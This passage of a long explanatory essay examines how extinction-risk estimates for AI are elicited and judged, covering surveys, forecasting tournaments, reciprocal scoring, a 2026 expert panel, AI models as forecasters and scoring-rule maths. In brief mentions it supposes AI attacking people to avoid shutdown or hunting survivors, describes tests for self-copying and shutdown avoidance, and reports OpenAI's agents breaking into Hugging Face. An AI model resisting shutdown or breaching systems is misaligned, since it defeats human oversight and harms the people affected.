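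Comparisons might help, because people often find it easier to say which of two events is more likely than to estimate the probability of either. An interviewer could ask whether extinction from AI by 2100 is more or less likely than getting ten heads in a row with a fair coin, about a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the respondent says "less likely", the interviewer tries 15 heads, about one in 33,000, and then 20, about one in a million. If she says "more likely", the interviewer tries five, about 3%. A few questions like these can place her estimate anywhere between one in two and one in a million. The starting point might still influence her answers, so different respondents should start with different numbers of heads.

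A scale that gives each tenfold step the same amount of space would also make room for small probabilities. If it ran from certainty down to one in a billion, its midpoint would be about one in 30,000. But no format is completely neutral. People often take the middle of a scale to be a normal answer, so this scale could pull estimates down, just as ordinary percentages may pull them up.

Interviewers can also ask respondents to compare AI with a risk that is better understood. Suppose the chance that an asteroid will cause extinction this century is one in a million, and a respondent says that AI is a hundred times as dangerous. Her answer implies a risk of one in 10,000. If she has already put the risk from AI at 5%, which is 50,000 times the asteroid risk, the interviewer can point out the conflict and let her decide which answer to change. Often she will have to think about the question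 properly for the first time, and her final answer may differ from both.

Researchers could compare the formats by asking about risks with known frequencies, since answers about extinction can't be checked. They could use each format to ask people for the yearly chance of dying in a plane crash or from a lightning strike, and see which one brings the answers closest to the records. A format that made people a thousand times too pessimistic about lightning would be a poor choice for questions about AI. Accurate answers would show that a format lets people express small probabilities when they have them in mind, though not that those people are good judges of extinction.

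### Insiders, chatbots and audiences

Some collections of opinions aren't meant to represent a wider group. In autumn 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more, a figure he considers absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews can therefore illustrate the reasoning of worried insiders, but they can't be used to estimate how many insiders are worried.

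In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. He warns that their answers aren't independent judgements, since they probably echo their training data, which include published polls of experts. If a chatbot gives the same 10% figure as researchers, it may therefore be repeating their survey rather than offering an outside opinion.

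*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of attendees at a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event, their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. Their median was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers.

People who give up an evening to hear about extinction from AI are probably more worried about it than average. AI Impacts' vague invitation limited this effect in its survey, but nothing did so in the Harvard poll. The Harvard question also included the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have led people to imagine AI development without new safeguards. It asked people to choose from ranges, while the AI Impacts question let them type any number, and more than two years of rapid progress separated the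 two polls. Nobody can tell from these figures how much each factor contributed to the gap.

The bands matter most for people who think the risk is tiny. Suppose the lowest band runs from 0% to 20% and the analyst counts everyone in it as 10%. A person who believes the risk is one in a million then adds as much to the average as someone who believes it is 10%.

The Harvard study also polled the audience after the event. Polling the same people twice is a good way to measure persuasion, if the comparison leaves out anyone who answered only once. But a change of mind after one talk doesn't show which answer was better. The listeners may have heard a strong argument for the first time, or a confident speaker may have swayed them temporarily. By Carlsmith's rule for consistent forecasters, someone who expects a talk to make her more worried should be more worried before it starts. If audiences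 reliably become more worried after such talks, they either underestimate the risk beforehand or overestimate it afterward. A third poll some months later, after the audience had also heard the opposing case, would help to show which.

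## Examining a forecasting tournament or panel

People who answer a survey can respond quickly without defending their estimates, and they earn as much for a careless answer as for a careful one. A forecasting tournament gives people months to think, makes them argue with those who disagree, and pays them for good work. If extinction estimates differ mainly because people haven't thought hard enough, a tournament should bring the estimates closer together.

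The best-known attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general.

### How the tournament worked

Participants estimated the chances of various disasters by dates up to 2100. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and a catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. Rose Hadshar, who wrote a summary of the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants refined their own forecasts while working in teams. Each team also wrote up its members' main arguments.

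Some participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by reaching them. Others replied that AI might need to succeed only once, and that it might attack people to stop them from shutting it down. Participants also disagreed about whether people would put AI in charge of critical systems, since some thought people would see this as too risky and others thought it would be too efficient to resist.

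The institute offered money for accurate forecasts of events it could check fairly soon, and for written arguments that persuaded other participants. It used a different method for dates after 2030.

### Reciprocal scoring

Nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a simple version in which the organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts another team's median forecast. The results are available within days.

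Suppose each forecaster predicts the other team's median, and the penalty is the square of the error in percentage points. Ana has studied the evidence and thinks the risk of extinction is 2%. The other team's members are as skilled as she is and have the same evidence, so 2% is also her best guess at their median. If the median is 3%, her penalty is 1. A teammate who said 10% to draw attention to the danger gets a penalty of 49, and another who said 50% without thinking about it gets 2,209.

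Ana's reasoning works only if she expects the other team to look for the truth. The method comes from a thought experiment by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which newspaper readers win a prize by choosing the faces that other readers will find prettiest. They can win by guessing each other's choices, without judging beauty themselves. Forecasters could likewise agree on a number in advance or settle on an obvious one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want organisers to set rules that make such strategies impractical or unattractive, so that honest effort is the best strategy.

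In earlier research, reciprocal scores correlated highly with ordinary accuracy scores, at least in the short run. That is a good reason to prefer the method to offering no incentive, but there is no comparable evidence for forecasts that run to 2100. Such evidence also might not reveal that teams can predict each other perfectly and collect the full reward even if both overlook the same danger. They would earn the same payments for a shared median of 0.4% whether the true risk was 0.004% or 40%.

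An old published median can make this worse. Suppose everyone knows that the experts' last median was 3%, but new evidence has convinced a forecaster that the risk is now 8%. If she expects the others to repeat 3%, she'll score better by predicting 3% herself. If others reason the same way, the new median will seem to confirm the old one even though many of them no longer believe it.

The 2022 tournament reduced this pressure by asking participants separately for their own forecasts and for predictions of what the experts and superforecasters would say. According to Hadshar, the reciprocal score depended on the predictions. A participant could therefore forecast 30%, correctly predict much lower medians, and still get a high score. This protected people with unusual opinions, but the score didn't directly reward them for accurate long-run forecasts of their own.

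### What the participants concluded

The table gives the median probability that AI will cause human extinction by each date. It also shows the medians for the 20% of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (29 people) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Top-scoring fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
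| Top-scoring fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030, but a figure such as 0.0001%, or one in a million, is hard to take literally. The public's answers in the follow-up experiment changed enormously with the answer format, and nobody has repeated the test on these participants. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament research, says "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

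The experts also disagreed among themselves, so it is misleading to describe 3% as "what AI experts think". At least three of the five top-scoring experts must have given 0.24% or less for 2100, while at least half of all the AI experts gave 3% or more. That difference within one group is more than twelvefold, larger than the gap between the two groups' medians.

In both groups, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates themselves. If reciprocal scores also measure skill at long-range forecasting, we should give these lower estimates more weight. Hadshar offers another possible explanation for the scores. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They may simply know each other's opinions, because they are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing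 forecasts.

A low score may also mean only that someone's opinion is unusual. A person who is far more worried than others, but assumes they think much as she does, will predict their opinions badly even if she is right about the risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. This shows that they misjudged the other participants' opinions, but it is much weaker evidence that they misjudged the risk from AI.

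Skilled forecasters don't all give low figures either. According to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 13 members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team that Scott Alexander admires, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. A takeover needn't kill everyone, so this estimate is closer to the low figures for extinction than it looks. Still, whether good forecasters dismiss the danger depends on which forecasters you consult.

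The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against about 2%), but they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests this is because people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, while AI might deliberately hunt down survivors. He also notes that the experts and superforecasters gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, for example on global warming. They disagreed about things that have never happened, and a track record on ordinary questions is hardest to apply to those.

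Superforecasters still considered AI important despite giving it a low probability of causing human extinction. When the institute asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Does the timing of powerful AI explain the gap?

Superforecasters might give low figures mainly because they expect powerful AI to arrive late. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 6%. Without it, the same superforecasters had given 0.225% for extinction caused by AI, and the experts had given 2%.

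The apparent increase, more than fourfold for superforecasters and threefold for experts, could come largely from a change of question rather than from the assumption. The later question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the same figures for extinction from any cause by 2100: during the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance and the median expert gave 6%. However, the people who answered weren't exactly the same.

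The answers still show that the experts and superforecasters disagreed about more than when powerful AI would arrive. Even when everyone assumed that it would arrive by 2070, the experts' figure was six times the superforecasters', so much of the disagreement must concern what happens afterwards.

### Why hardly anyone changed their mind

Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during the tournament, although they could earn money by persuading others. The experts and superforecasters were about as far apart after months of argument as they were at the start. If two people trust each other's judgement and share their evidence, their estimates should move closer together.

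Karger and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved embarrassingly wrong. Consistent with this, strong believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The same pattern could also arise without this bias, because someone can agree with everyone else about the next few years and still think the real danger comes later, as people who worry about superintelligence usually do.

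The tournament itself may also have made persuasion difficult. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, said the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15. McCluskey would have preferred to discuss a few central questions, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Another participant commented under the institute's announcement that feedback often took more than a week, and that their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous.

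About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways to do good and has long been concerned about extinction. The experts' median may therefore reflect who joined and stayed as much as what people learn by becoming experts, though that doesn't show that the experts were wrong.

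The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. However, Alexander reports that when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most didn't want to change their forecasts.

### A smaller group with more time to argue

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people and a single subject, AI. It chose 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and had them spend eight weeks trying to work out why they disagreed, a method researchers call adversarial collaboration. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were all experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and other people in effective altruism had recommended. Because the institute chose the groups for their disagreement, we can't use their figures to estimate how common either view is.

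The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, but the definition was narrower than usual. It covered only extinction and a collapse in which the world's population or economy would stay tiny for at least a million years. It excluded a future in which billions of people lived comfortably under the control of AI.

The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. These small changes had little to do with the debate, since many participants gave other reasons for them. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

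Lack of effort is a poor explanation for why neither side persuaded the other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both sides understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well.

### What would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute then asked both groups to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most had to have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said a real demonstration would affect them more than a theoretical argument. If no such finding came by 2030, the concerned group would be somewhat reassured, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities.

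The institute calculated that the answer to the METR question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

Even a question whose answer would greatly change one person's estimate may do little to settle the argument. In one of the institute's illustrations, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a certain event. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Few events could lower her estimate that much, yet 6.2% is still about 50 times the median sceptic's final figure.

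By Carlsmith's rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% can consistently give at most a 1.2% chance that she will ever raise her estimate to 10%. So two people this far apart can't both expect a single question to bring them close together, though the answer could still do so if it surprises at least one of them.

The two groups were mostly looking for different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Good news about alignment might therefore reassure the first group without affecting the second. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. This could be sensible, since informed peers may have noticed something important. But if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, a group can keep an estimate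 long after many of its members would have dropped it on their own.

### The disagreements that remained

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically useful thinking by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to replace humans in this way, or that many tasks would still require people.

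They also started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics expected it to change slowly, as it usually has, which made the rapid death of everyone seem unlikely. The concerned group thought about the many other species of large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents, and believed AI could have the same effect on us. Neither comparison settles the matter, because each depends on one feature of the past applying to AI. The concerned group were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future.

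The larger tournament provides some evidence that these differences go beyond AI. Participants who estimated higher risks from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from nuclear weapons and biological threats. Some of them may know more about all these dangers, or they may be more inclined to expect disaster.

Much of the disagreement disappeared when the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and a large fall in people's well-being because of AI. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

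The same sceptics could give both 30% and 0.12% because the figures cover different periods and outcomes. If the 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, a figure about 13 times smaller. The remaining 19-fold difference would arise because the 0.12% covers only extinction and near-permanent collapse. This calculation is rough, because the sceptics didn't spread their estimates perfectly evenly. Quoting only the 0.12% could badly misrepresent them. Many of them found even their low figures worrying. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of most people dying was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high".

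### The expert panel in 2026

More recent figures come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It covered a catastrophe on the same scale as in the 2022 tournament, with more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, but not extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives estimates for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the panel's median answers with those from 2022.

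| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

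A policy that only slowed AI down might cut the risk by less than a factor of five. A forecaster who imagines rapid progress may also imagine companies competing fiercely and governments failing to intervene, in which case her higher estimate reflects all three.

The experts' median for 2100 was 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026, while the superforecasters' median hardly changed, from 2.13% to the 2.4% that Insider.gr reports. The two expert groups consisted of different people, so the comparison is weak evidence that experts have become less worried, which would be surprising after four years of rapid progress in AI. The 2022 figure comes from only 30 AI experts, in a tournament that drew heavily on the effective altruism community. The experts' median was almost six times the superforecasters' in 2022 but only about twice as high in 2026, which shows that the gap between them depends a great deal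 on who counts as an expert.

In his review, Alexander considered whether the superforecasters' figure was already out of date. Between the summer of 2022 and his review the following year, forecasters on Metaculus raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%. He calculated that the superforecasters' figure would have risen to about 5% if they had changed their minds to the same degree. But he doubted that it would change much, because most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100 and mainly disagreed about whether it would cause a catastrophe. Three years later, the panel's estimate was 2.4%, which is closer to what he expected than to 5%.

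Experts on the panel attributed about two-thirds of catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. These shares depend partly on which disasters people blame on AI. Some experts thought AI would become so involved in every kind of disaster that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others thought nuclear war and pandemics would remain serious dangers even without AI.

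The probabilities were much higher for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, another expert study, reports a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk. Its definition of a catastrophe included a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Someone who compared this result with the panel's figures without checking the definitions would think the two groups of experts disagreed far more than they do.

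The panel finished answering a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its figures can't show whether that incident affected sceptics as the 2023 group said a real demonstration would. The institute planned to devote the next wave to the benefits of AI.

### Asking AI systems instead

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, in which four AI models make the forecasts. AIRO updates the forecasts every week, according to the institute. Each model searches the web and reads what it finds, then gives its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The institute publishes the models' median answer.

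The institute can ask AI models far more questions than it could ask people, who get tired, and it can repeat a question soon after important news. The best models now do about as well as superforecasters on the institute's own test of shorter-term forecasting, but that doesn't show that they can forecast a catastrophe decades away.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports four AI models' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. On 10 September their median estimate was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are two to three times those of the human experts on the panel. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median was 6%, the other two must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, so three models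 gave roughly similar estimates and one gave a much lower one.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who have worked separately. OpenAI made two of the four models and Anthropic the other two. Like the chatbots Kauk questioned, they may be repeating forecasts from their training data, and they can also look up published forecasts on the web, including the tournament's and the panel's. They may also repeat mistakes in what they read. For example, the institute's own launch post presents Dario Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within a few decades, although his figure had no deadline and wasn't limited to extinction.

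The median forecast can also change from week to week because a new model has entered the group, even if nothing has happened in the world. The institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. Harford gives the forecast for 2050 as less than 5%, instead of 6%. The models may have revised their answers, or he may have made a mistake, but a reader can't tell from the two numbers alone. To separate the effect of news from the effect of changes in the group, the institute could keep asking the old models the same questions for a while after the new ones arrive.

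The institute also asks how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected over the next six months. Each model first predicts the highest score any AI system will have reached on the capabilities index by then. It then estimates the risk assuming a score that, by its own forecast, had only a one in four chance of being beaten. On that assumption, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. The human experts also linked faster progress to greater danger, but the models could have learned that link from people's writing.

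AIRO also covers smaller harms, such as cyber incidents and human-caused epidemics. Harford sees an advantage in this, because we can observe smaller losses and might learn something from them about larger ones.

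## Checking whether past accuracy shows whom to believe

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk, so one way to choose between conflicting estimates is to compare how accurate the forecasters have been on other questions. This helps only if a track record can reveal the relevant mistake, such as saying 1% when the true risk is one in a million, and if people who forecast ordinary events well are also better than others at forecasting extinction.

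### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that parliament will pass a bill and it passes, her score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If parliament rejects it, her score is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

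The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast that a bill has an 80% chance of passing scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, if the bill passes and ln 0.2, or −1.61, if it fails. Scores closer to zero are better.

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by saying what they believe. If the forecaster thinks the bill has an 80% chance, she expects a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% would raise her expected score to 0.20, and hedging at 50% would raise it to 0.25.

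*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes the Brier score as having two components, calibration and resolution. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so his forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

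The two rules differ most in how they treat certainty. Someone who says 0% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but later successes can dilute it. The same forecast gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no amount of later success can make up for. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) reports that its superforecasters stayed at 100% for an interest-rate cut by the American central bank in September 2025, while markets were in the low 90s. The bank cut rates, so the superforecasters got a perfect logarithmic score of 0, but a market at 92% would have scored −0.08, which is almost as good. If the bank had left rates alone, a forecast of exactly 100% would have permanently ruined their logarithmic score.

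### The tournament's first results

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included many short-run questions, partly to find out whether accurate forecasters have different views about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

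Both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

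For the olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a logarithmic score of −3.77 and the experts' 8.6% gets −2.45. Across all four results, the experts' probabilities fit what happened about 65 times better than the superforecasters' did. That would be strong evidence for the experts if the results were independent. But rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four, and anyone who failed to expect it was likely to be wrong every time, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

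The superforecasters did better on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly whether or not it does.

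Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than extending current trends. The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. A method that always predicts no change would also have an excellent record on extinction until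 extinction happened.

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about extinction than inaccurate ones.

### What 38 questions can and cannot show

These results make it unlikely that short-run accuracy and estimates of extinction risk were strongly linked among the participants. They don't rule out a weaker link, because luck has a large effect on anyone's score over 38 questions. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as only about 0.15. In a study of 169 people, a correlation that weak would fall short of statistical significance about half the time.

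The study also had few poor forecasters for comparison, because so many participants were superforecasters. Someone who measured only professional basketball players might similarly find that height makes little difference to how well they play.

A larger sample wouldn't help much if people who disagree about extinction make the same short-run forecasts. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he expected the accuracy results to be "muddled" because his team had found surprisingly similar short-run forecasts from people who disagreed about long-run risk. If a sceptic and a worrier both predict the same test score for 2025, the actual score can't show which of them is right about 2100.

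Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result for another group, 421 people who forecast a year of AI developments. The half who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. Three-quarters of the whole group gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. The group's median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their revenue forecast was less accurate. They predicted that three leading AI companies would reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

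The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. Either answer would be stronger evidence about when powerful AI arrives than about whether it kills anyone.

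### Can a track record expose inflated tail risks?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster with a good record can still badly misjudge tail risks, which are rare and very harmful events such as extinction. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better record. The first may be slightly better at everyday questions but hugely overestimate tail risks.

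Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that he never goes below 1%. F is better by design, but they say we would need around a hundred million forecasts for a 95% chance that her average score beats his with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating tail risks from a track record.

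Their calculation leaves out constant factors, and including them raises the logarithmic figure to about two billion. But the numbers are this large only because the calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. One of them may get more questions whose probabilities are close to 50%, and such differences far outweigh F's tiny advantage.

If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is at least 1%, so only questions with a lower true probability affect the difference between their scores. Let ε be G's minimum, which is 0.01 here, and let p be a true probability below it.

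- If the event doesn't happen, F scores better than G by about ε − p.
- If it does happen, F scores worse than G by ln(ε/p).

F's average advantage is therefore about (ε − p) − p × ln(ε/p). Averaged over p from 0 to ε, this is ε/2 − ε/4, or ε/4. The variance comes almost entirely from the rare events that do happen. It is about p × [ln(ε/p)]², which also averages ε/4.

After N tail questions, F's expected lead is Nε/4, with a standard deviation of √(Nε/4). On a normal curve, she has a 95% chance of leading when her expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations. This gives

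N = 4 × 1.645² / ε ≈ 10.8 / ε

When ε is 0.01, N is about 1,080. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, one question in a hundred is a tail question, so F and G need to answer about 108,000 questions.

The normal curve is only a rough guide here, because we would expect only about five of the 1,080 events to happen. Calculating directly from the possible numbers of events gives F about a 93% chance of leading after 1,080 tail questions, and she needs about 1,400 to reach 95%. The equivalent for mixed questions is about 140,000. The simple formula therefore underestimates the number of questions needed a little, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

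The Brier score does about as well on shared questions. F's average advantage on a tail question is ε²/3, with a variance of about ε³/3. The same method gives the figures below.

| Questions that F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | About 100 million | About a trillion |
| The same questions, with true probabilities from 0 to 1 | Roughly 100,000 | Roughly 80,000 |
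| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | Roughly 1,000 | Roughly 800 |

Larger errors are easier to catch if someone has made forecasts about many events. Karger told 80,000 Hours that if one person says 1% and another says one in a million, "you'll never really know who was right", which is true for a single event. But if someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, there is only about a 5% chance that none will happen. If none does, we have good reason to think the forecaster's figures are too high. Telling one in a million from one in a billion this way would take about three million events.

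The events do have to be unrelated. Three hundred questions about whether different governments will fall this year could all depend on whether a world war breaks out, in which case they would provide far less evidence than three hundred unrelated questions.

Weather researchers already test forecasts of extremes separately. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that forecasts can be well calibrated overall but unreliable for extreme events, and offers ways to check. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) suggests penalising poor calibration on extremes when training a model. An organiser could test human forecasters by asking them all for the probabilities of the same thousand or more unlikely events with short deadlines. Such a test could in principle detect whether they overestimate rare events, but 38 mixed questions are far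 too few.

### Whether the skill would carry over to extinction

Forecasting other rare events accurately wouldn't show that someone can estimate the risk of extinction. Many rare events, such as volcanic eruptions or bank failures, have happened before, and a forecaster can do well by looking up how often. Extinction by AI has no past rate to look up. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an expert at predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. His election record wouldn't persuade them, because the two subjects have little in common.

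A poor record on rare events would be a reason to distrust a person's estimate of the probability of extinction, while a good record would only remove one doubt about it. Someone who gives 1% to events that happen once in 100,000 times may be treating 1% as the smallest probability worth mentioning, and could easily do the same when asked about extinction.

Researchers could also measure how quickly forecasting skill declines as questions become less familiar. They could check whether people who forecast well over one year also do so over eight, or whether people who are good at forecasting elections are also good at forecasting technology. If skill held up well in both cases, it would be more reasonable to expect some of it to carry over to questions about extinction, even though those are much less familiar. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the 2030 results to compare short-run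 accuracy with accuracy over five to eight years.

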